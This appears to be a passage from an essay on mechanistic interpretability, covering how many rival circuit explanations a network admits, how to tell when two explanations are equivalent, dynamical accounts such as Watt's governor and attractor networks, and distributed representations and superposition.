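A researcher can explain a network by finding a circuit that reproduces its behaviour and then interpreting the circuit's parts, or by positing an algorithm and then looking for its variables in the activations. The work on the Clock mostly began with the network's parts, while distributed alignment search begins with an algorithm.

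Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. For the circuit-first strategy, they ran every possible circuit on its own, with all other neurons and connections removed. They called a circuit perfect if it got every answer right. For each perfect circuit, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by choosing a cut-off that divides its activations into 0s and 1s.

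They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons. For the algorithm-first strategy, they tried only two formulas for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched the formulas' intermediate variables with an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 percent. They found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each formula. Neither strategy therefore identified a single algorithm or a single location.

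When Méloux and colleagues enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. These medians exclude networks where the search found none. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. The circuit counts are too low because the search covered only circuits that omit more than 30 percent of the network.

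Learning several tasks had the opposite effect. When networks with three neurons per layer learned up to six logic gates at once, the number of explanations for each gate fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, then did not change significantly. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall because a network that learns more tasks has less spare capacity. Large models learn an enormous number of tasks, so this is some reason to hope that they have fewer rival explanations, though they also have far more parts that such explanations could use.

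They also tested a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST images. It had two layers of 128 neurons, followed by much smaller layers. They searched only the last part, with layers of 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced its output. Any working circuit in the first part can be combined with any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits. This shows that multiple circuits can occur outside toy tasks. But the part they searched is about as small as the XOR networks, so the check gives little evidence about what happens inside large layers.

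### How different the explanations are

Most of these explanations are more alike than one would expect from the totals. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they posit different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. If two neurons carry the same information, someone who claims that the network uses a certain algorithm doesn't need to choose between them.

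Even the different algorithms can be hard to tell apart. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas on another XOR network and listed every perfect mapping they found. Only four formulas had any, twelve in total. One formula amounts to "at least one input is on, but not both", and another to "it is not the case that both are on or that neither is". These are the same rule with some of the labels reversed, and they map to the same neurons. The other two formulas repeat one of the checks. All twelve mappings therefore describe a network that detects "both" and "neither" and answers 1 otherwise.

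The paper also lists 24 interpretations of a single circuit in that network. Some differ only in a case that can't occur. For example, let X mean "the inputs aren't both on" and Y mean "neither input is on". One interpretation labels a neuron "X or Y" and another labels it "X". These labels give different values only when X is false and Y is true, which would require both inputs to be on and neither to be on. Merging the interpretations that give every neuron the same values on all four inputs leaves six. An intervention could force the neurons into a state that no input produces, which might distinguish some of the merged interpretations, but the circuit-first search doesn't use interventions.

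The remaining six differ in where they cut the activations into 0 and 1. Judging by the cut-offs, both neurons in the circuit's first layer have three levels of activation. They are most active when neither input is on, less active when one is, and least active when both are. A logic gate has only two values, so each interpretation must group the middle level with one of the others, and the circuit allows several groupings. It seems more natural to say that these neurons track how many inputs are on and that later neurons detect when exactly one is on. The search couldn't find this explanation because it covered only logic gates, so even a complete list of one kind of candidate can be a bad lot.

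The task also limits how much the tests can reveal. Two binary inputs allow only four cases, so there are only 16 pairs of base and source inputs for an interchange intervention. A network that adds two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 cases and 100 million pairs, which gives a false explanation many more chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues show that a perfect score on the usual criteria doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, but we can't conclude from such a small task that large networks have millions of genuinely different ones. They are still right that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why. The proof that unrestricted maps can align a network with any algorithm for its task is another reason not to assume the problem will disappear.

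### Different circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers often use for this work, has 32,491 connections between its attention heads, MLP layers, input, and output. Researchers can still look for several circuits and compare them.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that performs indirect object identification, the earlier task of choosing between two names. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, or 4.1 percent of all the connections in either. Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. In a further search, they found a circuit with three connections, and they could still find good circuits after removing any one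 of the three.

Earlier work found backup components in GPT-2, which take over when researchers disable the main ones. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are different because several of them exist side by side in normal operation. But when they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46 percent, even though the second circuit lost only 96 of its connections. Either those shared connections are essential, or other parts of the model interfere with the second circuit. In both cases, the second circuit doesn't keep working as before without the first. A model with 96 percent of its connections set to zero is also far from normal operation, and a search that selects connections for their success at the task may assemble a method that the intact model doesn't use.

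### Whether different circuits do the same job

Two circuits could have few connections in common and still carry out the same algorithm. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this is usually the case when circuits differ. They studied five Pythia models, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights, on a copying task. If a text contains the words A B C D and later repeats A B C, the model should continue with D. They ran this task under five conditions. Four used words from different frequency bands, from rare to common, and the fifth was a control that mixed all the bands. Three searches per condition in each model produced 75 circuits.

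In the largest model, two circuits from the same word band shared an average of 38.5 percent of their combined connections, compared with 36.6 percent for two circuits from different bands. The choice of band therefore made little difference beyond the variation between repeated searches. Makou and colleagues tested whether the differences mattered by adding connections found in only one condition's circuits to the connections common to all five conditions. The added connections improved accuracy in the other conditions 81 to 97 percent as much as in the condition they came from. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

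They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or recall an answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that copying and recall depended on different components. Connections specific to the circuit for one then gave no benefit on the other. So the tests can tell two mechanisms apart, at least when they differ as much as copying and recall.

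Another of their tests is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it looks. In the four larger models, they swapped activations between runs with words from different bands, and the output followed the swap at least 94 percent of the time. But the swap worked best late in the network, at layer 23 of 24 in one model. By then the activations probably contain the answer, so a swap would transfer it however the model had computed it. The best evidence comes from the attention heads. Language models are known to copy with the help of "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next. All 25 heads that behaved this way in the largest model had connections in the core common to all conditions.

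In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studies GPT-2 small on the task with two names and reaches a nearly opposite conclusion. He varied the search method, the way of disabling connections, the measure of success and several other settings, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. He then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how large the circuit is. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73 percent of the time. According to the most common statement (41 percent), the behaviour comes from many components, mainly in early layers. According to the next most common (28 percent), it comes from a few components, mainly in late layers.

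Some of this variation is due to size, since a circuit with thousands of connections can contain a small one in the late layers. But when Mahale left size out of the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the statements about layers still conflicted 27 percent of the time.

To test the argument that different circuits may do the same job, Mahale checked whether they succeed on the same examples. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60 percent of examples, barely more than expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. He concludes that the circuits aren't functionally interchangeable.

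The two studies differ in several ways that help to explain the conflict:

| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Copying a word | Choosing between two names |
| What they varied | The words, with one main search method | The search method and its settings |
| Accuracy of the circuits | At least 80% of the model's own, in the four larger models | From 51% for the smallest to 95% |
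| Main test of sameness | Average accuracy in other conditions | Agreement on individual examples |

The accuracy of the circuits matters most. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and circuits of that size were right about half the time, the same as guessing. Two circuits with chance accuracy won't agree beyond chance, whether the model has one mechanism or many. These small circuits may have passed because over half of the sample came from one measure of success, which usually gives high scores to circuits whose removal harms the model's performance. A few connections can be essential to a task without being able to perform it.

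This can't be the whole explanation, since kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the large, accurate circuits. But the circuits in Makou and colleagues' study may not do much better on this test. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on whether the answer was right in 78 to 93 percent of examples. Those circuits had average accuracies of 88 to 96 percent on the words used to find them, so they would agree on roughly 79 to 92 percent of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The two studies may therefore have found similar results and described them differently.

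Unrelated errors don't prove that the mechanisms differ, either. Two circuits could use the same method but fail on different examples because each is missing different supporting connections from the full model. The copying results favour one mechanism with interchangeable supporting parts. Mahale shows that researchers can't assume the same for the task with two names, but he hasn't shown that the model uses several algorithms for it.

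### Different neurons, same answer

The same question applies to claims about small groups of neurons. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported that removing 18 neurons changed a language model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons did not. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons must be removed to produce such an effect and whether removing different ones would also produce it. He used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons so that he could test all 4,096 subsets of each group.

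His questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone, for which the right answer in this example is Simba. This changed the preferred answer to the first step's answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while replacing the activations of random neurons never did. For the *Lion King* question, as few as four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

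In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases in which the right answer initially had a small lead, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large leads after seeing some of the data, and the samples are small, so the pattern needs confirmation. It makes sense, though, because the effects of the neurons mostly added up, so many different subsets could overturn a small lead. Two subsets that each change the answer may therefore be contributing to a single sum rather than computing the answer in different ways.

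Yavuz also found that, in a model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the margin in favour of the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The neurons supplied something the model needed in order to answer, but apparently no information about the particular country. The usual comparison with random neurons would not have revealed this.

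### When two explanations are equivalent

To count explanations, we need to know when two of them are the same. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This rule correctly counts the two XOR formulas with reversed labels as one explanation, since any network that fits one fits the other after relabelling.

Nobody can examine every possible implementation, so they approximate the test. Starting with two models, they:

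1. Make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't change the algorithm.
2. Measure how well a linear map can translate the activations of one model into those of another.
3. Check whether each model is closer to its own variant than to the other model.

If both models use the same algorithm, a model's own variant should be closer only about half the time. The results are converted into a score called congruity, which is 1 if a model's own variant is closer half the time and 0 if it is always closer.

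To test the congruity score, they built transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers used six algorithms, with 100 versions of each. Four algorithms sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Congruity was high between versions of the same algorithm, and averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The score can therefore show that two algorithms are similar without being the same, which a count of explanations can't do.

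They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task with two names, for which earlier studies had reported different circuits in the two families. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies but isn't fully independent of them, because the method relies on their circuits to determine which components can be safely altered. If a circuit omits something important, the variants may no longer use the same algorithm. The method compares whole models, so it can't yet be used to test whether two circuits in the same model do the same job. It also doesn't identify which algorithm the models share, so two models could score 1 even if researchers have misdescribed both.

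### The pragmatic reply

Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter. If an explanation lets us predict and control what a network does, we can use it, even if many others would work equally well. When critics objected that the interventions in distributed alignment search could work through normally dormant pathways, its defenders gave this reply among others, saying that the resulting explanations still supported prediction and control.

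Claims about the effects of interventions hold even when many explanations pass the same tests. "Patching these 12 neurons makes the model answer Simba" remains true even if patching many other groups would do the same. The claim that a circuit is sufficient for a task under the test conditions also holds. But a rival explanation that predicts equally well would make the claim that a network adds by carrying much less certain, though no less useful. It would also be a mistake to speak of "the circuit" for a task when several pass, because that implies there is only one.

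Uniqueness sometimes matters even for practical purposes. To prevent a model from giving a certain answer, someone has to block every way the model can produce it. If two separate groups of neurons can each produce the answer, an explanation that mentions only one of them is enough to predict the answer and to make the model give it, but disabling that group leaves the other still able to produce it.

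Incompatible explanations also matter to regulators, because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems generally work. Mahale argues that such a document is worth little if another competent analyst, using the same tools with different but reasonable settings, would have written something incompatible. He proposes accepting a statement only if a large share of the reasonable settings lead to it. The most common statement about GPT-2 came from 41 percent of the settings, below his most lenient threshold of 80 percent.

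Researchers who can't choose one explanation can still say what all the successful ones have in common. For the XOR network with twelve mappings, they could say that it distinguishes "both" and "neither" from the remaining case, without choosing a formula or a set of neurons. For the copying task, they could describe the induction heads and leave open which supporting connections the model needs. Such claims are less specific and still depend on which kinds of explanation the researchers considered, but they don't depend on which successful explanation someone found first.

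## Non-computational explanations as rivals

Every candidate so far has been an algorithm or a circuit that might implement one. But some explanations of a system's behavior involve no algorithmic steps, and neural networks might be among the systems they suit best. Some philosophers of mind defended such explanations as an alternative to the view that cognition is computation.

### The Watt governor

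In "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed that cognition might be a dynamical system, a set of quantities whose changes over time depend on one another. His example was the governor, a device that James Watt adapted from windmills to keep a steam engine running at a steady speed.

An engineer could give this job to a computer, which would repeat a cycle:

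1. Measure the speed of the engine's flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed. If they match, go back to step 1.
3. Measure the steam pressure, then calculate how much it should change and how far to turn the steam valve.
4. Turn the valve and go back to step 1.

Watt's governor has no such cycle. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball on the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage closes the valve a little, which slows the engine down. When it runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens. Van Gelder gives this equation for the arms:

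d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the speed of the engine, n is the gearing between engine and spindle, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is friction at the hinges. The spinning throws the arms outwards, gravity pulls them down, and friction stops them from swinging forever. A second equation describes how the engine's speed changes with the valve opening, which depends on θ. The angle and speed therefore continuously affect each other. The device stores no values for later use and has no separate steps for measuring and calculating.

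Van Gelder suggested that brains, bodies and their surroundings may be coupled in the same way. He later called this the dynamical hypothesis and gave several general reasons for it, such as that thinking happens in real time and often has to get its timing right. Particular models are better evidence. For example, people can wag their two index fingers slowly either in parallel or in mirror image, but if they keep speeding up in parallel, they slip into mirror image. Scott Kelso and his colleagues explained this with an equation for a single quantity, the difference in phase between the fingers:

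dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Mirror-image movement (φ = 0) is always stable, but parallel movement (φ = 180°) is stable only while b is more than a quarter of a. In the model, b/a falls as the fingers speed up, so the equation predicts the slip from parallel to mirror-image movement without including any instruction to change pattern.

The governor itself supports the hypothesis much less. It proves that a device can regulate something without calculating, but not that brains work this way.

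### Whether the arm angle represents the speed

Van Gelder also claimed that the governor works without representations. Bechtel disagrees in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. On his view, one thing represents another if some user uses it as a stand-in for the other, and the valve uses the arm angle as a stand-in for the engine's speed. The equation supports him. When the arm angle is constant, cos θ = g/(l(nω)²), so each steady speed above a minimum has its own angle. With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 44 degrees when the spindle turns 50 times a minute and about 60 degrees when it turns 60 times a minute.

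Van Gelder rejected this reading partly because engineers explain the governor without mentioning representations. Bechtel answers that they still rely on the angle registering the speed, and would point this out to anyone who didn't see how the device worked. Van Gelder also objected that the angle lags behind the speed whenever the speed changes. The lag makes the angle temporarily wrong, but a representation can be wrong. Van Gelder's deepest objection was that angle and speed determine each other continuously, a relationship he thought too subtle for the notion of representation. Bechtel sees no reason why something can't stand in for a quantity while also helping to change it.

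Bechtel's argument is the stronger one. The angle carries information about the speed, the valve uses that information, and the angle can be wrong, so it meets the three conditions for representation that Geiger and colleagues set for networks. But a system can represent a quantity without running an algorithm, and the governor does, because it has no sequence of steps.

We can still divide the governor into components even though it doesn't work in steps. Bechtel identifies three, which work on different principles: steam pressure drives the flywheel, centrifugal force lifts the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. He compares this with fermentation, which biochemists first tried to explain as a simple chain of reactions. They still divide it into component reactions, but now understand these as forming a system full of loops, in which some reactions supply what others use up.

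### What the claim could mean for a network

Unlike the governor, a language model works in steps, at least at the level of arithmetic. Its layers run in a fixed order, each one finishes before the next begins, and the computer stores the numbers in between.

This doesn't settle much, because a computer can also simulate a governor by calculating the angle and speed at thousands of successive instants. The simulation consists of steps, but the best explanation of how the simulated engine keeps its speed is still the one about arms and valves. Van Gelder made the related point that one machine can be several systems at once, and his hypothesis concerned the highest level that helps to explain the performance. For a network, the claim to assess is that, above the level of arithmetic, no description in algorithmic steps adds anything to a description of the network's dynamics, geometry or statistics.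 Anyone who accepts this must deny that the network runs any compact algorithm, whether carrying, rounding or one of their competitors.

Calling the network a dynamical system is about as informative as saying that it computes, and isn't enough to support a non-computational explanation. Beer, who has spent much of his career building dynamical models, argues in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* that the mathematical idea of a dynamical system is too weak by itself to be a scientific theory of anything.

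Van Gelder proposed a narrower definition, on which a system is dynamical if its behaviour depends on distances between its states. A typical digital computer is not dynamical in this sense, because its behaviour depends on which symbol is in a given place, and no symbol is nearer to one than to another. Networks are dynamical because a small change to the activations usually has a small effect. This includes the networks that add on a circle, where nearby numbers have nearby angles. But the Clock and the Pizza are still algorithms, because an algorithm's intermediate values can be continuous quantities.

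### Three bits in eight stable states

David Sussillo and Omri Barak's 2013 paper "Opening the Black Box" gives a good example of an explanation by dynamics. They trained a recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself at every moment, to remember three bits. The network has three inputs and three outputs. Occasionally a brief pulse of +1 or −1 arrives on one input, and the matching output must move to that value and stay there until the opposite pulse arrives on the same input.

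To find out how the network did this, they searched for states in which it would stay put if nothing disturbed it. If x is the list of activations and dx/dt is how fast they change, such states are the places where this quantity is zero:

q(x) = ½ |dx/dt|²

The network has eight stable states, one for each combination of three bits. These states are attractors, meaning that the network returns to them from nearby states. Saddle points lie between them, drawing the network in from most directions and pushing it away along a few. A pulse moves the network past a saddle point into the region around another attractor, where it settles.

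A programmer would describe the same network as a three-bit register with one rule: when a pulse arrives on a channel, write its sign to the matching bit, and otherwise change nothing. We can translate between the two descriptions by labelling each attractor with the bits it stores. If we move the network from one attractor to another, its outputs change as the register's do when we overwrite the corresponding bits. So the network implements the register by the standard of causal abstraction, and the attractors explain how it holds each bit despite noise.

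The translation also works for systems that nobody designed to have discrete states. In 2007, Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer used simulated evolution to produce small circuits that control when an artificial creature opens its mouth. One smell meant edible food and another meant inedible food, but the meanings occasionally swapped, so the creature had to learn from what it had just eaten. The simplest successful circuits had three neurons with continuously varying activity. When the researchers recorded that activity at the end of each smell and each reward or punishment, the states fell into separate clusters. Treating each cluster as one state gave them a finite-state machine with two cycles, one for each pairing of smells with food.

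They cautioned that the machine only summarises the circuit's normal operation and isn't equivalent to its dynamics, but they also wrote that the circuits work by implementing such machines. Both statements can be true, because the machine captures which cluster follows which but not the path between them.

### Where the two descriptions part

The register and the attractors agree as long as every pulse has full strength. Weak pulses can separate them, as a simplified model of a single bit shows. Let x be the stored value, let it start at −1, and let a pulse of strength p add 2p to it. A full pulse then takes x from −1 to +1. Here are three systems that might store the bit:

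- A register ignores any pulse weaker than 0.5 and otherwise writes its sign.
- A pair of attractors follows dx/dt = x − x³ between pulses, so x drifts to +1 if it is positive and to −1 if it is negative.
- A limited adder keeps whatever total it has reached, but never goes above +1 or below −1.

All three give the same answers to full pulses, so training on full pulses alone wouldn't favour one over the others. Their responses to pulses of strength 0.4 are different:

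| | Value after one weak pulse | After a second one at once | After a second one much later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Attractors | Back to −1 | Settles at +1 | Back to −1 |
| Limited adder | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

One weak pulse moves the attractor system to x = −0.2, and it then drifts back. If a second pulse arrives within about 1.9 units of time, x hasn't yet fallen below −0.8, so the pulse carries it past zero and the bit flips. We can't predict this from a register's rule, because a register keeps no record of the earlier pulse. We could add a fading memory of recent pulses to the rule, but that would be close to writing out the dynamics in words.

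The limited adder gives a graded response where the register would either switch or stay the same. If a network gave a graded response when we patched its activations part of the way towards another value, the register would be the wrong explanation. The network could still have an algorithm, such as "add each pulse to the total and stop at the limits", because a graded response counts against algorithms with discrete values. Anthropic researchers ran a test of this kind when they fed Claude a blend of two country names, and the middle layers did switch.

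### How a language model counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, published by Anthropic in October 2025, is the most detailed geometric account of a language model so far. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, places line breaks in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track the number of characters in the current line, although its input consists of tokens that aren't labeled with their lengths.

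The researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve, most of which fits in six dimensions. Neighbouring counts lie close together on it. The curve bends as a compromise between a straight line, which would use only one dimension but make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart, and a separate dimension for every count, which would use too many dimensions. They also describe the count with a small set of features, each active over a range of counts, with wider ranges for larger counts.

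Attention heads in the early layers compute the character count from the lengths of the tokens. Other heads compare it with the line width, which the model has computed from earlier lines, by rotating one curve so that it lines up with the other when the count is a certain distance short of the width. Several heads use different distances, and together they estimate the remaining space fairly precisely. The model then combines this estimate with the length of the next word. It represents the two quantities along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

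This geometry carries out an algorithm. The model counts the characters, subtracts the count from the line width, and breaks the line if the next word is longer than the difference. If the width is 50 and the count is 44, six characters remain, so the model should break the line before an eight-letter word. It subtracts through the rotation and compares through the perpendicular directions. Without reference to these steps, the curve would be an unexplained shape in the activations.

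The geometry does add a prediction that the three steps leave out. If the count becomes blurrier as it grows, the model should make more mistakes near the end of long lines, whereas exact subtraction would be equally reliable at any length. The researchers also found that inserting certain strings, such as "@@", could disrupt the line breaks. Attention heads that normally attend to the start of the line attended to the inserted string instead. Neither the three steps nor the shape of the curve predicts this error, which depends on how the heads find the start of the line.

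In other cases, the geometry of a model's activations is much better established than any steps of an algorithm. Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. An ideal observer who sees the sequence so far can give each hidden state a probability, and these three probabilities fix a point in a triangle. The points for different sequences form a fractal. They worked out this pattern from the statistics of the process and then recovered it from the transformers' activations with a linear map.

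That prediction is impressive, but it isn't about the network's algorithm. The obvious algorithm would update the three probabilities after each token, but a transformer can't do this in order for a sequence with more tokens than it has layers. It must reach the same probabilities, or good approximations, in some other way. Similarly, the circles in networks that do modular addition fit both the Clock and the Pizza algorithms. These geometric findings show what the intermediate values are and how the network arranges them, but not how it computes each one from the last.

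### A physics of learning

A different alternative is to explain networks by how they learn. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues that a theory of this kind is already emerging and proposes to call it learning mechanics. The analogy is with physics. Training moves a network through the space of possible weights as forces move an object through ordinary space:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L

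Here θ stands for all the weights, L is the error on the training data, ∇L is its gradient and η sets the size of each step. Everything in this equation can be measured, so the paper attributes the difficulty to the complexity of the process rather than to any hidden part. It calls for a theory like the mechanics of gases, which predicts overall quantities without following every particle. Scaling laws, for example, predict how a model's average error falls as the model grows.

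According to the paper, mechanistic interpretability aims to be the biology of deep learning, learning mechanics should be its physics, and the two should support each other. This is convincing for quantities like average error, since a law that predicts the error of a model twice the size is compatible with any algorithm the model might use. But the paper also includes hidden representations and final weights in what the theory should cover, and mechanistic interpretability tries to explain those too. Even there, a proof that training on line breaks always produces a curved representation of the count would explain why the model has the curve, but we would still need to find out what later layers do with it.

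Such a theory could help with the problem of the bad lot if it predicted which algorithms training tends to produce. Such predictions are mostly a hope so far, because the established results concern idealised networks and aggregate quantities.

Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction for minds. Bechtel argues that some dynamical models explain a behaviour by deriving it from a law, as one derives a gas's temperature from its pressure and volume, while most of cognitive science explains behaviour by a system's parts and what they do. He thinks the two kinds of explanation are compatible. Zednik (2011) objects to treating dynamical explanations as a single type, since some describe mechanisms. In *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, Mitchell expects a full account of cognition to need both computational and dynamical ideas, and suggests asking how structures that process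 information, such as the eight attractors, can emerge in a dynamical system.

### When explanations compete

Ranking explanations makes sense only if they are rivals. The cases above suggest that two explanations are rivals only if they predict different results for some possible intervention or input.

| Pair of explanations | Where their predictions differ |
|---|---|
| Watt's governor and the governor that works in steps | A disturbance that begins and ends between two measurements |
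| Watt's governor with and without talk of representation | Nowhere |
| The register and the attractors | Two weak pulses in quick succession |
| Exact subtraction and the blurred count | How errors increase with the length of the line |
| Counting characters and breaking lines without a count | Replacing the count with one from another line |
| A scaling law and any particular algorithm | Nowhere |

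By this test, van Gelder and Bechtel don't have rival explanations of the governor. They agree about what the valve will do if someone holds the arms at a given angle, and disagree about whether to call the angle a representation. The computer-controlled governor is a rival, because it can't respond to a disturbance it never measures.

Some of these conflicts depend on how much a researcher claims. If the register description is meant to cover only full pulses, it doesn't compete with the attractor description, but it becomes a rival when someone uses it to predict how the network will respond to weak pulses. Interpretability papers rarely specify which inputs their explanations cover, so it's hard to tell whether a dynamical account of the same network contradicts those explanations or adds detail to them.

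Dynamical explanations can also compete with one another, and experiments can decide between them. Hu and colleagues describe a study of mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, neurons on both sides of the brain showed activity that predicted the movement. Each side might have maintained this activity alone, both might have held a copy, or each might have depended on the other. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but quickly returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the wait ended. This supported the view that either side can maintain the activity and restore it in the other.

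For networks, researchers can apply the test only after deciding which alignment maps they allow, since unrestricted maps would leave no algorithms in competition.

The broad claim that an algorithm's steps add nothing to the dynamics is harder to test. Someone who knew all the weights could calculate the result of every intervention, so no correct algorithm could predict something that the complete dynamics doesn't. But the same reasoning would make attractors and curves superfluous, since the weights determine those too. The claim is worth testing only as a comparison between short descriptions. Researchers could describe the steps and the geometry at about the same length and see which description better predicts the results of interventions that neither was fitted to.

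In the line-break example, someone who knows only the steps can predict that replacing a count of 44 with a count of 30 will stop the model from breaking the line, since an eight-letter word now fits. Someone who knows only that counts lie on a curve can't predict this without also learning what the model compares the count with, and that comparison is one of the steps. The non-computational explanation does better with two weak pulses in quick succession, because we can predict the flip from the attractors but not from the register.

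## Distributed explanations as rivals

A network can run an algorithm without storing any of the algorithm's variables in a separate location. Researchers who call a network's knowledge "distributed" sometimes mean only this. Others mean that the network has no single algorithm, just many partial rules that together produce the right answer. Only the second claim conflicts with inferring that the network implements a specific algorithm.

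### Three features in two units

In interpretability research, a "feature" is a property of the input that a network represents. In a distributed representation, the network encodes each feature across many units, and each unit helps to encode several features. The carry a network stored as the sum of two units was easy to undo, since rotating the axes gave it an axis of its own. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, is harder to undo.

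Suppose a network has two units and needs to represent three features: the text is French (F), mentions a price (P), or is inside quotation marks (Q). It can give each feature a direction, with 120 degrees between any two:

F = (1, 0), P = (−0.5, 0.87), Q = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activations are the sum of the directions of whichever features are present. A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results.

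| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading of F | Reading of P | Reading of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| P | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| F and P | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| F, P and Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so a feature that occurs alone comes through perfectly. When two features occur together, each comes through at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

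Neither unit represents anything by itself. If only P is present and we set the second unit to zero, later layers read a weak P and an equally weak Q. Removing the whole P direction is more precise, but it still lowers the reading of F from 1 to 0.75 when only F is present. No rotation can fix this, because a two-dimensional space can't have three perpendicular axes. With linear alignment maps, we could only approximately match this network to an algorithm that has F, P and Q as separate variables.

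### Spread out or absent

Suppose a network adds by carrying and stores the carry as a faint pattern across 3,000 units. Patching one of these units will do almost nothing, but patching the whole pattern will still make the network carry. The carry is harder to find than if it were stored in a single unit, but the evidence for it is just as good.

The inference fails if no such pattern exists. The network might instead add 47 and 38 using thousands of partial rules, such as "if both numbers are between 30 and 50, favour answers between 60 and 100" and "if one number is odd and the other even, favour odd answers". Carrying and rounding would then be a "bad lot", a set of candidate explanations that are all false.

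A network can use a lookup table and still implement an algorithm. A child who adds by carrying, for example, looks up 7 + 8 in a memorised table of a hundred single-digit sums. The schoolbook method is an algorithm because it uses that table repeatedly, following a few rules that build on one another's results. A memorised list of 10,000 sums lacks this structure. A network can fall anywhere between the two, so we need to ask how many rules it uses and whether they share intermediate values.

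### Rules as approximations

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky took a position between these two in "On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism" (1988). Fodor and Pylyshyn, who thought that only language-like symbols could explain systematicity, allowed that a neural network might be the hardware on which a symbolic mind runs, in which case symbolic rules would describe the mind exactly. Smolensky replied that the exact laws of intuitive thought apply to the activity of many small units, and that symbolic rules describe this activity approximately, as Newtonian mechanics describes a quantum system. Newton's laws predict the flight of a ball very well but fail for an electron in an atom, and quantum mechanics explains why.

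Smolensky's example was a network that answered questions about a simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the current when a resistance rises. It contained no statement of Ohm's law, only many weak constraints on which changes go together. Given a consistent question and unlimited time, it would settle on an answer that obeyed the law, as if it had applied a rule. If the question was contradictory or time was too short, it would still give an answer that satisfied many of the constraints, whereas a system of strict rules might produce no answer.

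On this view, "the network implements carrying" is a weaker claim than it would be under causal abstraction. It means that carrying predicts what the network does to within a stated error, for a stated range of inputs and interventions. For example, a network might implement carrying for sums of up to six digits, with outputs that match the algorithm's in 98 percent of interventions.

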